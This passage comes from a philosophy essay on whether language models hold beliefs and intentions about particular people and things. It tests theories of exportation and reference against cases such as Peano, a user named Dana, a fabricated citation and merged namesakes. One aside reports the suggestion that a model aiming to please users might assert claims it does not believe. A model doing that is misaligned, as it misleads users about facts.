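For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions, so one degree of belief seems to be enough. For the best models, the probability the model stated when asked for a number did over 90 per cent as well as all the other answers together. The weaker models often required a higher probability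 to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words, a mistake the strongest models largely avoided.

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. The study covered only single decisions, and most of the prompts told the model what to aim for, so it tested beliefs but not whether models have desires of their own.

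It also leaves open whether the beliefs are about particular things. The kidney prompts use the phrase "this patient" but identify the patient only by a profile, such as a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4, no diabetes and no high blood pressure. The profiles come from a US national health survey, so there presumably is such a man. If a second man had given the same survey answers, the prompt and the model's tendencies to respond would have been the same. The predictions would also have been just as good if the model had only the general belief that people with this profile rarely have kidney disease. As with Lucie's credit score, if the belief is about the first man, that is because the data came from him.

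The Werewolf prompts look more promising because they name a player, such as "Jamie", and include a transcript of the discussion (the players were language models). A model that votes to eliminate Jamie seems to suspect someone in particular, as Ralph suspects the man in the brown hat. But if another game with another Jamie had produced the same transcript, the model would have voted the same way. Burge's Alfred would also have behaved the same way with either apple in front of him, and nobody concludes from this that his belief is about neither apple. Successful prediction can show that the model has a belief, but an interpretationist also has to look at where the transcript came from to say which Jamie the belief is about.

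### Representations and plans

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

They collect five conditions on representation from competing theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. Much of their evidence comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could use the network's internal states to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered those states,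 the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The researchers had also withheld from training the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on those, so it had not simply memorised games.

An Othello square is not much like Peano, but Goldstein and Levinstein also report a study of names. Gurnee and Tegmark examined Llama-2, a model trained on text alone. From the model's state at the last token of a place name, they could estimate where the place was, and the estimates closely matched the real map. They could estimate the dates of events in the same way.

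Llama-2 has never seen Rome, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain through people's writing may be enough to connect it to Rome. This chain is like Koch's chain for names, except that it ends in a state of the network instead of a word in the output. A representationalist needs such a state for a belief about Rome.

The evidence about action is more mixed. A coding agent built on a language model can break a task into parts, write the code, run tests and try again when its plan fails. We can naturally describe this as acting on beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. But the user sets the goal, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the agent's training and instructions may not add up to a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt can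 change behaviour greatly. Smolin and Wilder's results reduce that worry for capable models, because one number could account for their answers to 16 different prompts, but the results don't extend to long plans.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention another possible explanation of the instability. A model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and produce sentences it does not believe. In that case, a model that agrees with a user that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic might have no false belief about Peano.

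### Beliefs about tokens

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have any beliefs about the individuals they name, even *implicit* ones. A person may be unable to put an implicit belief into words. On their account it consists of information in an internal system whose units correspond to things, and whose units have properties that vary systematically with the properties of those things. Their argument is roughly this:

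1. A system has an implicit belief about an individual only if it has an internal unit that corresponds to the individual in this way.
2. A language model's states encode only statistical relations among tokens.
3. States that encode only relations among tokens do not correspond to individuals in this way.
4. So a language model has no implicit beliefs about individuals.

They illustrate the difference with a question about getting from Jackson Heights to NYU. Sita thinks of the neighbourhood and the university, remembers which train connects them, and answers. A model given the same question has no memories of Jackson Heights, only stored information about which tokens are likely to occur together. They also deny that a model could have a mental file on someone, since it would have no information about that person to put in the file.

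The findings about representation put premise 2 in doubt. In Llama-2, the states for place names vary systematically with the places' locations, which is very close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of an implicit belief. They could reply that writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so the model has only picked up relations among tokens. That may well be how its states came to vary with location. But then relations among tokens can carry information about places, and premise 3 is false. The argument needs a sense of "only" that makes both premises true, and such a sense is hard to find.

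The map is not conclusive evidence of belief, however, because a separate program may extract information that the model never uses. A match with the map doesn't rule this out, though Li and colleagues addressed the same worry about the Othello network by altering its states. The match also can't show whether the states track Rome or only what people write about it, and the same doubt applies to any states about Peano.

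Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument for premise 2. Developers can train the same kind of network on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words, let alone for words that refer to things. This requirement seems too strong. A small child has beliefs about her mother before she has any about what names refer to, and her neurons carry no labels either. They could answer that the child can see her mother, whereas a text-trained model has only the name "Peano", so it must at least treat the name as a name. That is fair, but a model can do this without a separate belief that "Peano" refers to someone. It can do it through how it uses the name, for instance by applying what it has stored under "Peano" when a later sentence calls him "he" or "the Italian logician".

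### Whose belief it would be

If there is a belief about Peano, it is not obvious what has it. The information about him is in the trained weights, which all of a model's conversations share, and Chalmers takes weights to encode dispositional beliefs, the kind that people keep while they are asleep. But the same weights can produce a historian who admires Peano and a rival who thinks him a fraud, and it would be odd to credit the weights with both opinions. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore identifies what users talk to with a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, on which the believer would be the model as it runs on one conversation, partly because its attention steps carry much more from earlier tokens to later ones than the transcript records. They also take seriously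 two views on which the character that the model presents helps to determine the boundaries between minds. Keeling and Street think it plausible that the character itself has beliefs and that it emerges from the exchange between the user and the model. Jonathan Birch thinks that a lasting character is an illusion, since computers in different cities may process successive steps of a conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 90 cases five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so two conversations with the same weights can come to differ over whether Jamie is a werewolf. None of these views about what has the belief changes whom a belief about Peano concerns, because what the model learned about him in training reaches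 the conversation and the character through the same weights.

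## The exportation test applied to language models

We assume here that a language model has beliefs. The test is whether we can infer from "The model believes that a is F", and the fact that a exists, that a is such that the model believes it to be F. Devitt thinks that a report containing a name is true only if the belief already concerns the name's bearer. To avoid assuming the answer, we can start from a sentence that the model accepts and ask whether accepting it gives the model a belief about a particular person or thing. Devitt's condition also requires that a model can borrow names from the text it trains on or reads. Koch's account of training makes this plausible, so we assume it too.

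### Peano and Dana

Suppose the model accepts "Peano was Italian". A causal chain runs from people who knew Peano, through writers and the training text, to the weights that help produce the answer. On Devitt's condition, this chain is enough for the model to believe of Peano that he was Italian. Kaplan's conditions give the same result, because a large model has plenty of mostly accurate information that came from Peano. Rhee worries that a causal chain alone gives too thin an account of reference, and Kaplan's vividness requirement adds some of what Rhee finds missing.

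Devitt and Kaplan would disagree about a model whose only source on Peano was Luke's one-sentence article. The model would have a causal chain to Peano but almost no accurate information about him, so Devitt would export the name and Kaplan would not.

Suppose a user opens a chat with "Hi, I'm Dana, and my sourdough won't rise", and the model accepts "Dana is new to baking". The training text mentioned thousands of people called Dana, but the name in this chat came from the user. She can use her own name, and the chain from her to the model has a single link. On Devitt's condition, the model believes of her that she is new to baking.

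The causal chain behind the model's use of "Dana" may even be better than the one behind its use of "Peano". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, largely because training treats people's posts as data. That objection has less force against Dana's greeting, because she addressed it to the system that is answering her. Someone could therefore accept that a chat passes on her name while doubting that training passes on Peano's.

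Kaplan would say no, at least at first. The model's conception of Dana is of her and may well fit her, but it is built from a first name and a failed loaf, which makes it hardly more vivid than one drawn from a headline about B. J. Ortcutt. After two hundred messages about her kitchen, her job and her grandmother's recipes, the conception might be vivid enough. That seems too late, since a person answering a baking helpline would have a belief about the caller from the first minute, and it would be false if this caller turned out to be a professional baker. Kaplan could reply that how much vividness we require depends on our interests, and that we require little for a helpline.

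The belief about Dana would last only as long as the conversation, since the weights contain nothing about her. If the software saves the note "The user is Dana, who bakes" and adds it to next week's prompt, the model borrows her name again from the note, through a chain one step longer.

### The programmer who didn't sign

Suppose a model is repairing a program and finds a function that ignores every error. The model accepts the sentence "Whoever wrote this function was in a hurry". Kavita wrote the function two years ago. Does the model believe of Kavita that she was in a hurry?

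A causal path runs from Kavita through the file to the model, but nobody along the way has used a name for her. The model has her code but has not perceived her, so on Devitt's condition the description can't be exported, just as "Jack the Ripper" can't. Kaplan would accept that the description denotes Kavita and is of her, because she caused what the model is reading. For him, it fails only because it isn't vivid enough, like "the murderer" for Holmes at the start of a case. Ten thousand more lines by the same programmer, with comments about the same hated deadline, might make it vivid enough for Kaplan, but it would still fail Devitt's condition.

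Kaplan is therefore stricter than Devitt about Dana and may be more lenient about Kavita. Kavita's case also shows a weakness in Devitt's condition. If she had ended one comment with her initials, the model could have borrowed them as a name, and it would then have believed of her that she was in a hurry. Adding two letters seems too small a change to make that difference. Devitt could reply that borrowing is always this easy, and that Luke's link to Peano consists of one misleading sentence.

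Sosa's unrestricted rule allows the description to be exported as long as exactly one person wrote the function. Dorr's view fits what people would say. Kavita's manager could read the model's review and tell her, "It thinks you were in a hurry." If she then asked whether the model had formed a view of her, the manager could answer that it had no idea she existed. In *Propositional Attitudes and Cognition*, da Costa (2018) seeks a position about halfway between Sosa and Kripke by treating exportation in terms of cognitive abilities instead of rules of conversation. On such a view, it might matter whether the model could pick out other functions by the same programmer.

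Crane would presumably treat the model's thought as general, like the thought that someone stole the wallet. The model would have a particular programmer in mind only if it began to collect information about that programmer and use it elsewhere. If two people wrote the function together, the description fits neither of them, so even the unrestricted rule doesn't permit exportation.

### The author who doesn't exist

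Suppose a model is asked for sources on salt marshes. It cites "L. Hartwick (2017), *Tidal Memory in Coastal Sediments*" and accepts "Hartwick is a geologist", but neither the paper nor the person exists. Exportation then fails on every view, because it requires that Hartwick exists. The model's use of the name can be traced back to writing about many real people called Hartwick, which made the surname a plausible continuation, but none of that writing was about this supposed author.

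An opaque report of the belief might still be true. Devitt allows that we must talk more cautiously about reference when a term is empty. We can say that the model believes that Hartwick is a geologist without implying that there is someone whom it believes to be a geologist, much as we can say that Leverrier believed that Vulcan was a planet.

A geologist in Leeds might happen to be called L. Hartwick, though no training text mentions her. Kaplan and Devitt would both deny that the model has a belief about her, because she had no part in producing the name. But if the model thinks of its author as "the geologist called L. Hartwick" and she is the only geologist with that name, the unrestricted rule makes her the object of the belief.

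A fabricated citation can also contain a real name. If the model attributes an invented paper on musical harmony to Peano, the name still has its usual causal history, so the model has a false *de re* belief about Peano, that he wrote the paper. With a name like "J. Smith", it may be unclear whether the model is drawing on information about a particular Smith or only producing a likely surname. The same doubt arises in Kripke's example of the teacher who said that George Smith squared the circle.

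### One name for two women

Suppose one Anna Berg is a botanist and another is a sailor with an Olympic medal. If the model reliably uses context to tell them apart, it has two names with the same spelling, and a belief report using either name can be exported to that name's bearer. The difficult case is a model that has merged them and accepts "Anna Berg studies mosses and won an Olympic medal" as a sentence about one woman.

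Mandelkern and Linzen would count a model as part of many speech communities because its training data are diverse. Botanists and sailors may each use "Anna Berg" unambiguously, for different people, and the model inherits both uses. This explains where the two causal chains come from, but it doesn't separate the information about the two people that training has combined.

On Devitt's view, the merged term may be indeterminate, as in Ralph's muddle of Ortcutt and Wyman. Kaplan would look for an accurate and vivid core for each woman. If he found both, the model would believe, falsely of the botanist and truly of the sailor, that she won a medal. Cappelen and Dever's principle would favour the sailor if most of the information came from her.

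Views without a causal requirement have the most trouble here. Crane can say that the model has one person in mind, but the role of the thought doesn't determine which person. The unrestricted rule applies only if the term denotes someone, and the description "the moss expert with the Olympic medal" fits nobody. The ordinary name is ambiguous, so a reporter who uses it has to choose a bearer before exporting anything. The obvious explanation for why these two women are candidates is that information about both reached the model.

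A shared account can cause the same confusion on a smaller scale. If Dana's brother continues her chat without giving his name, the model associates what he says about himself with the name "Dana".

### A horse on camera and a bakery in a search result

Suppose a user at a racecourse points a phone at a horse and asks a model about it, and the model accepts "That horse is lame". Light from the horse reaches the phone's sensor, software turns the image into vectors, and the network processes them along with the vectors for the user's words. If this counts as perception, "that horse" is designational and can be exported from the belief report. The model could then ground a name in the horse, whereas it can only borrow the names "Peano" and "Dana".

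Kaplan's comparison of names with photographs nearly decides the case on his account. The model's conception is of this horse, and it may be vivid enough if the image is clear. If the animal is actually a mule, Kaplan has to find an accurate core in the model's conception, while Devitt and Sterelny need only a general category that fits the mule, such as "animal". If the picture is computer-generated, there may be no horse at all, and the inference fails as it does for Hartwick.

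As with Alfred and the two apples, what the belief is about depends on which horse was there. If the phone had been pointed at an identical stablemate, the model would have given the same answer, but its belief would have been about the stablemate.

A search tool can give a model contact with an object by a route other than training. Suppose a user asks when the oldest bakery in Ghent opens. At first the model has only that description, which is no more exportable than "the shortest spy" on Devitt's or Kaplan's conditions. The software then returns a page on which a local food writer calls the bakery "Vermeulen" and says that it opens at seven. The model can now borrow the name, through a chain that runs from the shop to the writer, the page, the search software and the prompt. Only the writer in this chain has perceived the shop, so the model's contact with it, like its contact with Peano,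 comes through other people's words.

Suppose the writer is wrong about which bakery is the oldest, and it is really Claes, which opens at nine. Devitt and Kaplan would then allow a belief about Vermeulen but not about Claes. The unrestricted rule allows both, because the model accepts "Vermeulen opens at seven" and also "The oldest bakery in Ghent opens at seven". The model would then have a true belief about Vermeulen and a false belief about Claes, a shop it has never come across.

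### The verdicts compared

In the table, "yes" means that the name or description can be exported from the belief report, so that the model believes something of the person or thing. The role column uses Crane's test of whether the model has one thing in mind, and adds the condition that the thing exists.

| Case | Designational condition (Devitt) | Three conditions (Kaplan) | Role in thought (Crane) | Unrestricted exportation (Sosa) |
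|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peano, known from many texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana, after one message | Yes | Probably not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Kavita, known only from her code | No | Not without much more code | No | Yes |
| Hartwick, from a fabricated citation | No | No | No | No |
| Anna Berg, two women merged | Indeterminate | Yes, of each with a vivid core | Doesn't settle which | Only once the reporter picks a bearer |
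| A horse seen through a camera | Yes, if this is perception | Yes, if the image is clear enough | Yes | Yes |
| A bakery found by a search tool | Yes | Yes, if the page says enough | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for Dorr, because his verdicts would change with the conversation, or for Hawthorne and Manley, because they offer no rule for deciding these cases. Hawthorne and Manley could accept the "no" for Kavita on the ground that "whoever wrote this function" expresses a general thought.

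Most of the disagreements have little to do with machines. If a human programmer were repairing Kavita's function, Devitt, Kaplan and Sosa would disagree in the same way. The horse case is an exception, because nobody doubts that a person at the racecourse can see the horse. The assumption about borrowing is also specific to machines, and without it Devitt's verdicts on Peano, Dana and the bakery would all change to "no".

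### Cicero without Tully

Marcus Tullius Cicero is sometimes called "Tully" in older English books. Suppose a model accepts "Cicero denounced Catiline" and rejects "Tully denounced Catiline". Causal chains link both names to the same man, so both can be exported under Devitt's condition. The model then believes of Cicero that he denounced Catiline, and also believes of Cicero that he didn't. As with Ralph and Ortcutt, neither the model nor the rule need be at fault. But we can no longer predict the model's answer from the transparent reports, because it depends on which name the question uses.

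Kaplan's account can sometimes avoid the clash. If the model knows a great deal under "Cicero" and next to nothing under "Tully", only "Cicero" is vivid enough to export. We then can't infer anything about what the model believes of the man from its rejection of the "Tully" sentence.

Hintikka's rule, on which a believer must know who the thing is, has a stronger consequence. Let c stand for "Cicero" and t for "Tully", and let □ mean "in every world compatible with what the model believes". Aloni's version of the rule then lets us derive the following:

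1. c = t
2. If "Cicero" is exportable, ∃x (x = c ∧ □ x = c).
3. If "Tully" is exportable, ∃y (y = t ∧ □ y = t).
4. If both are exportable, x and y are the same man in every one of those worlds, so □ c = t.

Line 4 means the model believes that Cicero is Tully. If a model doesn't believe this, we can export at most one of the names, and the rule alone doesn't determine which.

Real models do give different answers when the same thing is called by different names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name, using Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers from an alternative name to the main article. One of the 13 models they tested, Pythia-12B, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that he is an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack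 Back. A model can also be right only under the alternative name. Pythia-12B said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

In a preliminary check of Pythia-12B on other data, 23.7 per cent of such pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. The main study found that changes of punctuation or accents affected answers least, and aliases and abbreviations affected them most, which suggests that not every change of answer is random noise. Larger models were often more consistent, though not always, and the instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini, were not fully consistent either. The study did not include the most capable models.

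A wrong answer about Jack Back is weaker evidence than the case of Cicero and Tully requires. A model that calls him an actor hasn't thereby rejected the sentence "Jack Back is a DJ", and it may have failed to retrieve what it had stored. But if it accepts the sentence with one name and not with the other, the denial "The model doesn't believe Guetta to be a DJ" is again ambiguous, true on one reading and false on the other.

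The results suggest that the model's two files are not entirely separate, and that what it learns under one name partly supports its answers under another. For several models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the data mentioned a person under any name and how often they used the particular name in the question. When the question used the person's main name, total mentions predicted accuracy even after they controlled for how common that name was. The name's frequency mostly did not predict accuracy once they controlled for total mentions. The correlations were small. For Pythia-12B, they were 0.148 for total mentions and −0.009 for the name's frequency. Still, Ralph's two separate sets of mental sentences may be too simple a picture of such a model.

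### Understanding other people's belief reports

Whether a model's own beliefs can be exported is a separate question from whether it understands opaque reports of someone else's beliefs. A dog may have beliefs about its owner without understanding any belief report. A short program could apply Aloni's rules to sentences about Ralph and get every inference right, but nobody would credit it with a belief about Ortcutt. Researchers have mostly tested whether models understand the sentences.

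Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested two older models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they name a thing or describe it. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that Gagarin was the first. They kept only names and descriptions that the model could already connect, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors whether two sentences were equivalent.

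The classifier was right every time, but it could have managed this just by noticing verbs such as "wants". So the researchers joined a clause containing such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one of them. Noticing the verb no longer helped, and accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large. With GPT-2-XL, the classifier answered "equivalent" for most pairs, so it was right about 85.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5 per cent of the others.

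Wu and colleagues also proved that a language with opaque contexts cannot give every expression one fixed meaning. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" meant the same thing everywhere, and a sentence's meaning depended only on the meanings of its parts, then "Lois believes Superman is a hero" would have to mean the same as "Lois believes Clark Kent is a hero". To test whether this affects learning, they trained small networks on an artificial language of logical formulas. A classifier using the vectors of a GPT-style network identified equivalent formulas with 98.8 per cent accuracy. When they changed the language so that some symbols could alter the meaning of others, accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent.

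Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, tested RoBERTa on texts such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her." If Mary has no particular dentist in mind, "her" should refer to Mary. If "a dentist" is replaced with "that dentist", there has to be a particular dentist, and changing "believes" to "sees" should matter much less. RoBERTa responded to both the verb and the choice between "a" and "that", but the effect of the verb didn't shrink with "that" as it should have. The model seems to have learned two separate tendencies without learning how they combine.

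Some inferences reported as model failures are correct. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) collected examples in which a model swapped two terms for the same thing. One model inferred that if Mary taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16, she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256, which is a mistake on the natural reading. But Saba also objects to the inference from "John knows Maria" and "Maria is a talented dancer" to "John knows a talented dancer", which is correct even if John has never heard that she dances. Saba gives no counts, and he blames the errors on neural networks being purely *extensional*, meaning sensitive only to what terms stand for. The results of *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) count against this explanation, because people did better at tasks that depend on what a description stands for,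 and language models did better at tasks that depend on its meaning.

Newer research mostly tests whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test of 13,000 questions, some of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes even if X is false. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, a later version of the study covered 24 models. The most recent ones could tell true statements from false ones more than 90 per cent of the time but had difficulty with beliefs introduced by "I believe that".

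Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models' errors about users' beliefs came largely from misunderstanding the task. The ten open-weight models they tested often checked whether X was true instead of answering whether the user believed it. When X was false, answers whose reasoning checked the facts were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised their average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent across four expressions of belief, including "I think" and "I am certain". So the models could often report the user's belief once they understood the question.

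These questions repeat the user's words exactly, so a model can answer them without knowing that swapping two names may change a belief report's truth. *UniToMBench* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this, with questions about people who are mistaken about an identity. GPT-4o answered 75 per cent of them correctly, and 92.5 per cent when prompted to take the person's perspective first. The same prompting method lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 87.5 to 57.5 per cent. The paper *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran an older test on newer models, using 174 sets of questions about conversations, including who has access to a given piece of information. It found that the models still did worse than people, but this test also measured how well they track what each person knows, not whether they can tell when one name may replace another.

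## Intentions: what reference needs and what it permits

On Devitt's condition, a model has beliefs about Peano or Dana only if it can borrow their names. Kripke thought that a borrower must intend to use a name for whatever his source used it for. If a model needs such an intention, there is a danger of going in a circle:

1. The model's word "Peano" refers to Peano only if the model intends to use it for him.
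2. The model can intend this only if it can already think about Peano.
3. A model trained on text can think about Peano only by using words that refer to him.

The model would need the reference to have the intention and the intention to have the reference, so it could never acquire either.

Luke also knows Peano only through a word, but he can still use it to refer to Peano, because Kripke's requirement is weaker than line 1. An intention can be *de re* or *de dicto*, just as a belief can, and Luke doesn't need a *de re* intention about Peano. He only needs to intend to use the name for whoever the article's author meant. That intention is *de dicto* with respect to Peano, since Luke could have it whoever the author had been writing about. Once he has borrowed the name, he can use it to form beliefs and intentions about Peano himself. A model could do the same if it can have the weaker intention,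 or if it doesn't need one.

### Which bat is in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need a speaker's intentions to give them meaning because so many words are ambiguous. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means in her sentence, even though the situation and her listeners' interpretation both favour the other meaning.

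They give many such cases. Something "in the boot" may be in the back of a car if the speaker is using British English, or in a piece of footwear if she is using Canadian English. A boy of 130 centimetres is "quite tall" if Sita is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she is comparing him with people in general. They conclude more generally that a sound or mark gets its meaning from conventions, not from anything in the sound or mark itself. Many conventions are possible, and on their view the speaker's intention determines which ones she is following, so even a word that seems unambiguous means nothing without an intention.

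The speaker need not be able to state her intention. On their account, an *implicit* intention is a connection between a thought and behaviour, so if Sita's thought about the flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she intends to talk about the mammal. They think a language model could intend, in this sense, only to predict a token. Readers find meaning in its output because they pretend a competent speaker produced it. The pretence is often useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly will learn something from an answer that mentions "bats" if she takes the word to refer to the animal.

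Sita's mistake shows that an intention can override the context, but the context may still matter when no intention overrides it. Intentions may not always override the context, either. *Proximal intentions intentionalism* discusses an example of Kaplan's. Without turning to look, he points at the place on his wall where a picture of Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it shows one of the century's greatest philosophers. But somebody has replaced the picture with one of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president. Kaplan seems to have said something false about the Agnew picture, although he meant the Carnap one. A defender of intentions can answer that he also intended to talk about whatever he was pointing at.

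Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases is more helpful to a defender of language models. Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the earlier speaker's intention settles what "bat" means in her report. So someone else's intention can resolve an ambiguity in a speaker's words. They regard such uses as rare, and among people they probably are, but a model trained on text might almost always use ambiguous words this way.

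They would reply that Sita defers to the earlier speaker, and that deferring is itself an implicit intention, though not a demanding one. In their version of Luke's story, a woman called Lucy defers to the writer of a web page because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it and tends to use his name to express her thoughts about him. Whether a model can defer in a similar way depends on whether it has internal states that work like concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such states because of how they process tokens. The experiments on internal features and place names count against that argument, though they don't show that any model defers.

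### How slight the intention could be

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model must have some intention for its names to refer, but argue that any such requirement must be easy to meet. A speaker need not intend a name to refer to whoever fits her main beliefs about its bearer. Luke believes that Peano proved incompleteness and wants to tell the truth, so he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved it, yet his word refers to Peano. A speaker also need not think "I am using this word as my community uses it", since most people refer successfully without ever thinking this, and a small child could not even explain it. That leaves an implicit representation of oneself as one speaker among others, and an intention to follow the name's established use.

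That intention is *de dicto*, so a speaker can have it before she can think about Peano in any other way. Ants lack it and Luke has it, but Mandelkern and Linzen find it hard to say whether language models do. Someone might argue that models lack it because intending requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds, or goals of one's own. But Mandelkern and Linzen cite a proposal that models learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps to predict their words. This is weaker support for models having the intention themselves than it may seem, because a biographer can represent Napoleon's intentions without sharing any of them.

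Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an intention to follow the community's use can't determine which kind of bat is in the window, since the community uses the word for both kinds. They are right about "bat", and the objection also applies to shared names such as "Aristotle". But it doesn't apply to "Peano" as long as the community uses that name for only one man.

### Taking words as they come

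In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Pepp drops the intention requirement. She explains why in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, using a distinction of Kaplan's. On a *subjectivist* view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, while on a *consumerist* view they get it from the language, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp holds that human speech gets its meaning from both sources, and a model's output only from the language. She thinks people who call the output's meaning an illusion have overlooked that source.

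Pepp thinks that a speaker's having a thing in mind can fix what a name refers to, but she also recognises uses of names where the speaker has nothing in mind, such as reading an unfamiliar name off a roll call. If a model has no intentions, presumably all its uses of names are like this. Pepp is not alone in giving up the requirement for names. Ostertag notes that Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch also deny that reference depends on deference.

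If Pepp is right, line 1 is false and the circularity does not arise. But her answer does not support *de re* belief, since the parrot's word refers to Peano too. Consumerist meaning also seems to require that the language already contains the word, so it is hard to see how it could cover a name a model has just made up.

### Names that a model makes up

*Bibliotechnism* is Lederman and Mahowald's name for the view that a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions and only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. In their broken photocopier example, the word "Shakespeare" as written by a biographer has *basic* reference, because an agent produced it directly, and the copies have only *derivative* reference.

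Language models constantly write new sentences, which a photocopier never does. To defend the comparison between them, Lederman and Mahowald start with a much simpler program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word it prints can refer, because it is a copy. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order by accident.

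A program could take in that sentence and replace the name with another from its data, printing "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The program reliably preserves the sentence's grammar, so the new sentence inherits its structure from one text and its name from another. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar with *intelligibility*. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on.

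Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves it. If someone copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* carelessly enough, the copy would not have Carson's meanings. Their point is fair for sentences, but a badly garbled copy could still contain the names of the pesticides she wrote about.

Made-up names fit the comparison less well. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there calls him Marion Starlight. In a stronger version, a model draws a new picture with typed characters,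 names its parts and then describes it. No writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model produced them.

If models have no intentions, perhaps the new names get their reference from people's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- *People who grade a model's answers in training.* Models that never had this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and they could probably coin names too.
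- *The model's creators.* One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. This is also an objection to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which relies on designers' purposes.
- *The user.* A program could have generated the prompt at random, and the resulting name would seem to refer just as well.
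- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet days, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak would not be an English word.

They conclude that the difficulty disappears if the model itself has intentions, since it could then introduce names as people do. They take this as some evidence that models have intentions, and add that interpretationists have independent reasons to think so. They also have some sympathy for the alternative of keeping the photocopier comparison and denying that the made-up names refer.

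A simpler explanation may be that "Marion Starlight" is a descriptive name, like "Jack the Ripper", introduced by a description whose words all inherit their meanings. But this description hardly singles out Robespierre, since Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something besides the listed facts must determine that. An intention could do so, but so could the information the model drew on when it wrote the passage, if most of it came from Robespierre. Cappelen and Dever's principle would require nothing more. The example is therefore better evidence that something inside the model connects the new name to one man than that the connection is an intention.

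Lederman and Mahowald's discussion also suggests how to avoid the circle. They point out that the intention to introduce a name involves a kind of reference an agent can make without language, for instance by pointing. A text-trained model can't point at Robespierre, but it has his old name. It might intend to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, or for whatever "Robespierre" refers to. If old names inherit their reference without any intention, as Koch and Pepp hold, the model has them from the start and could use them to think about their bearers, then introduce new names for those bearers.

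### The oldest file

Intentions also matter for what a system does. Suppose Noor tells an agent built on a language model to free some disk space by deleting the oldest file in a folder. The agent lists the folder, finds that the file with the earliest date is hr_0417.db, and deletes it. The file was the company's payroll. We could report the agent's intention in three ways:

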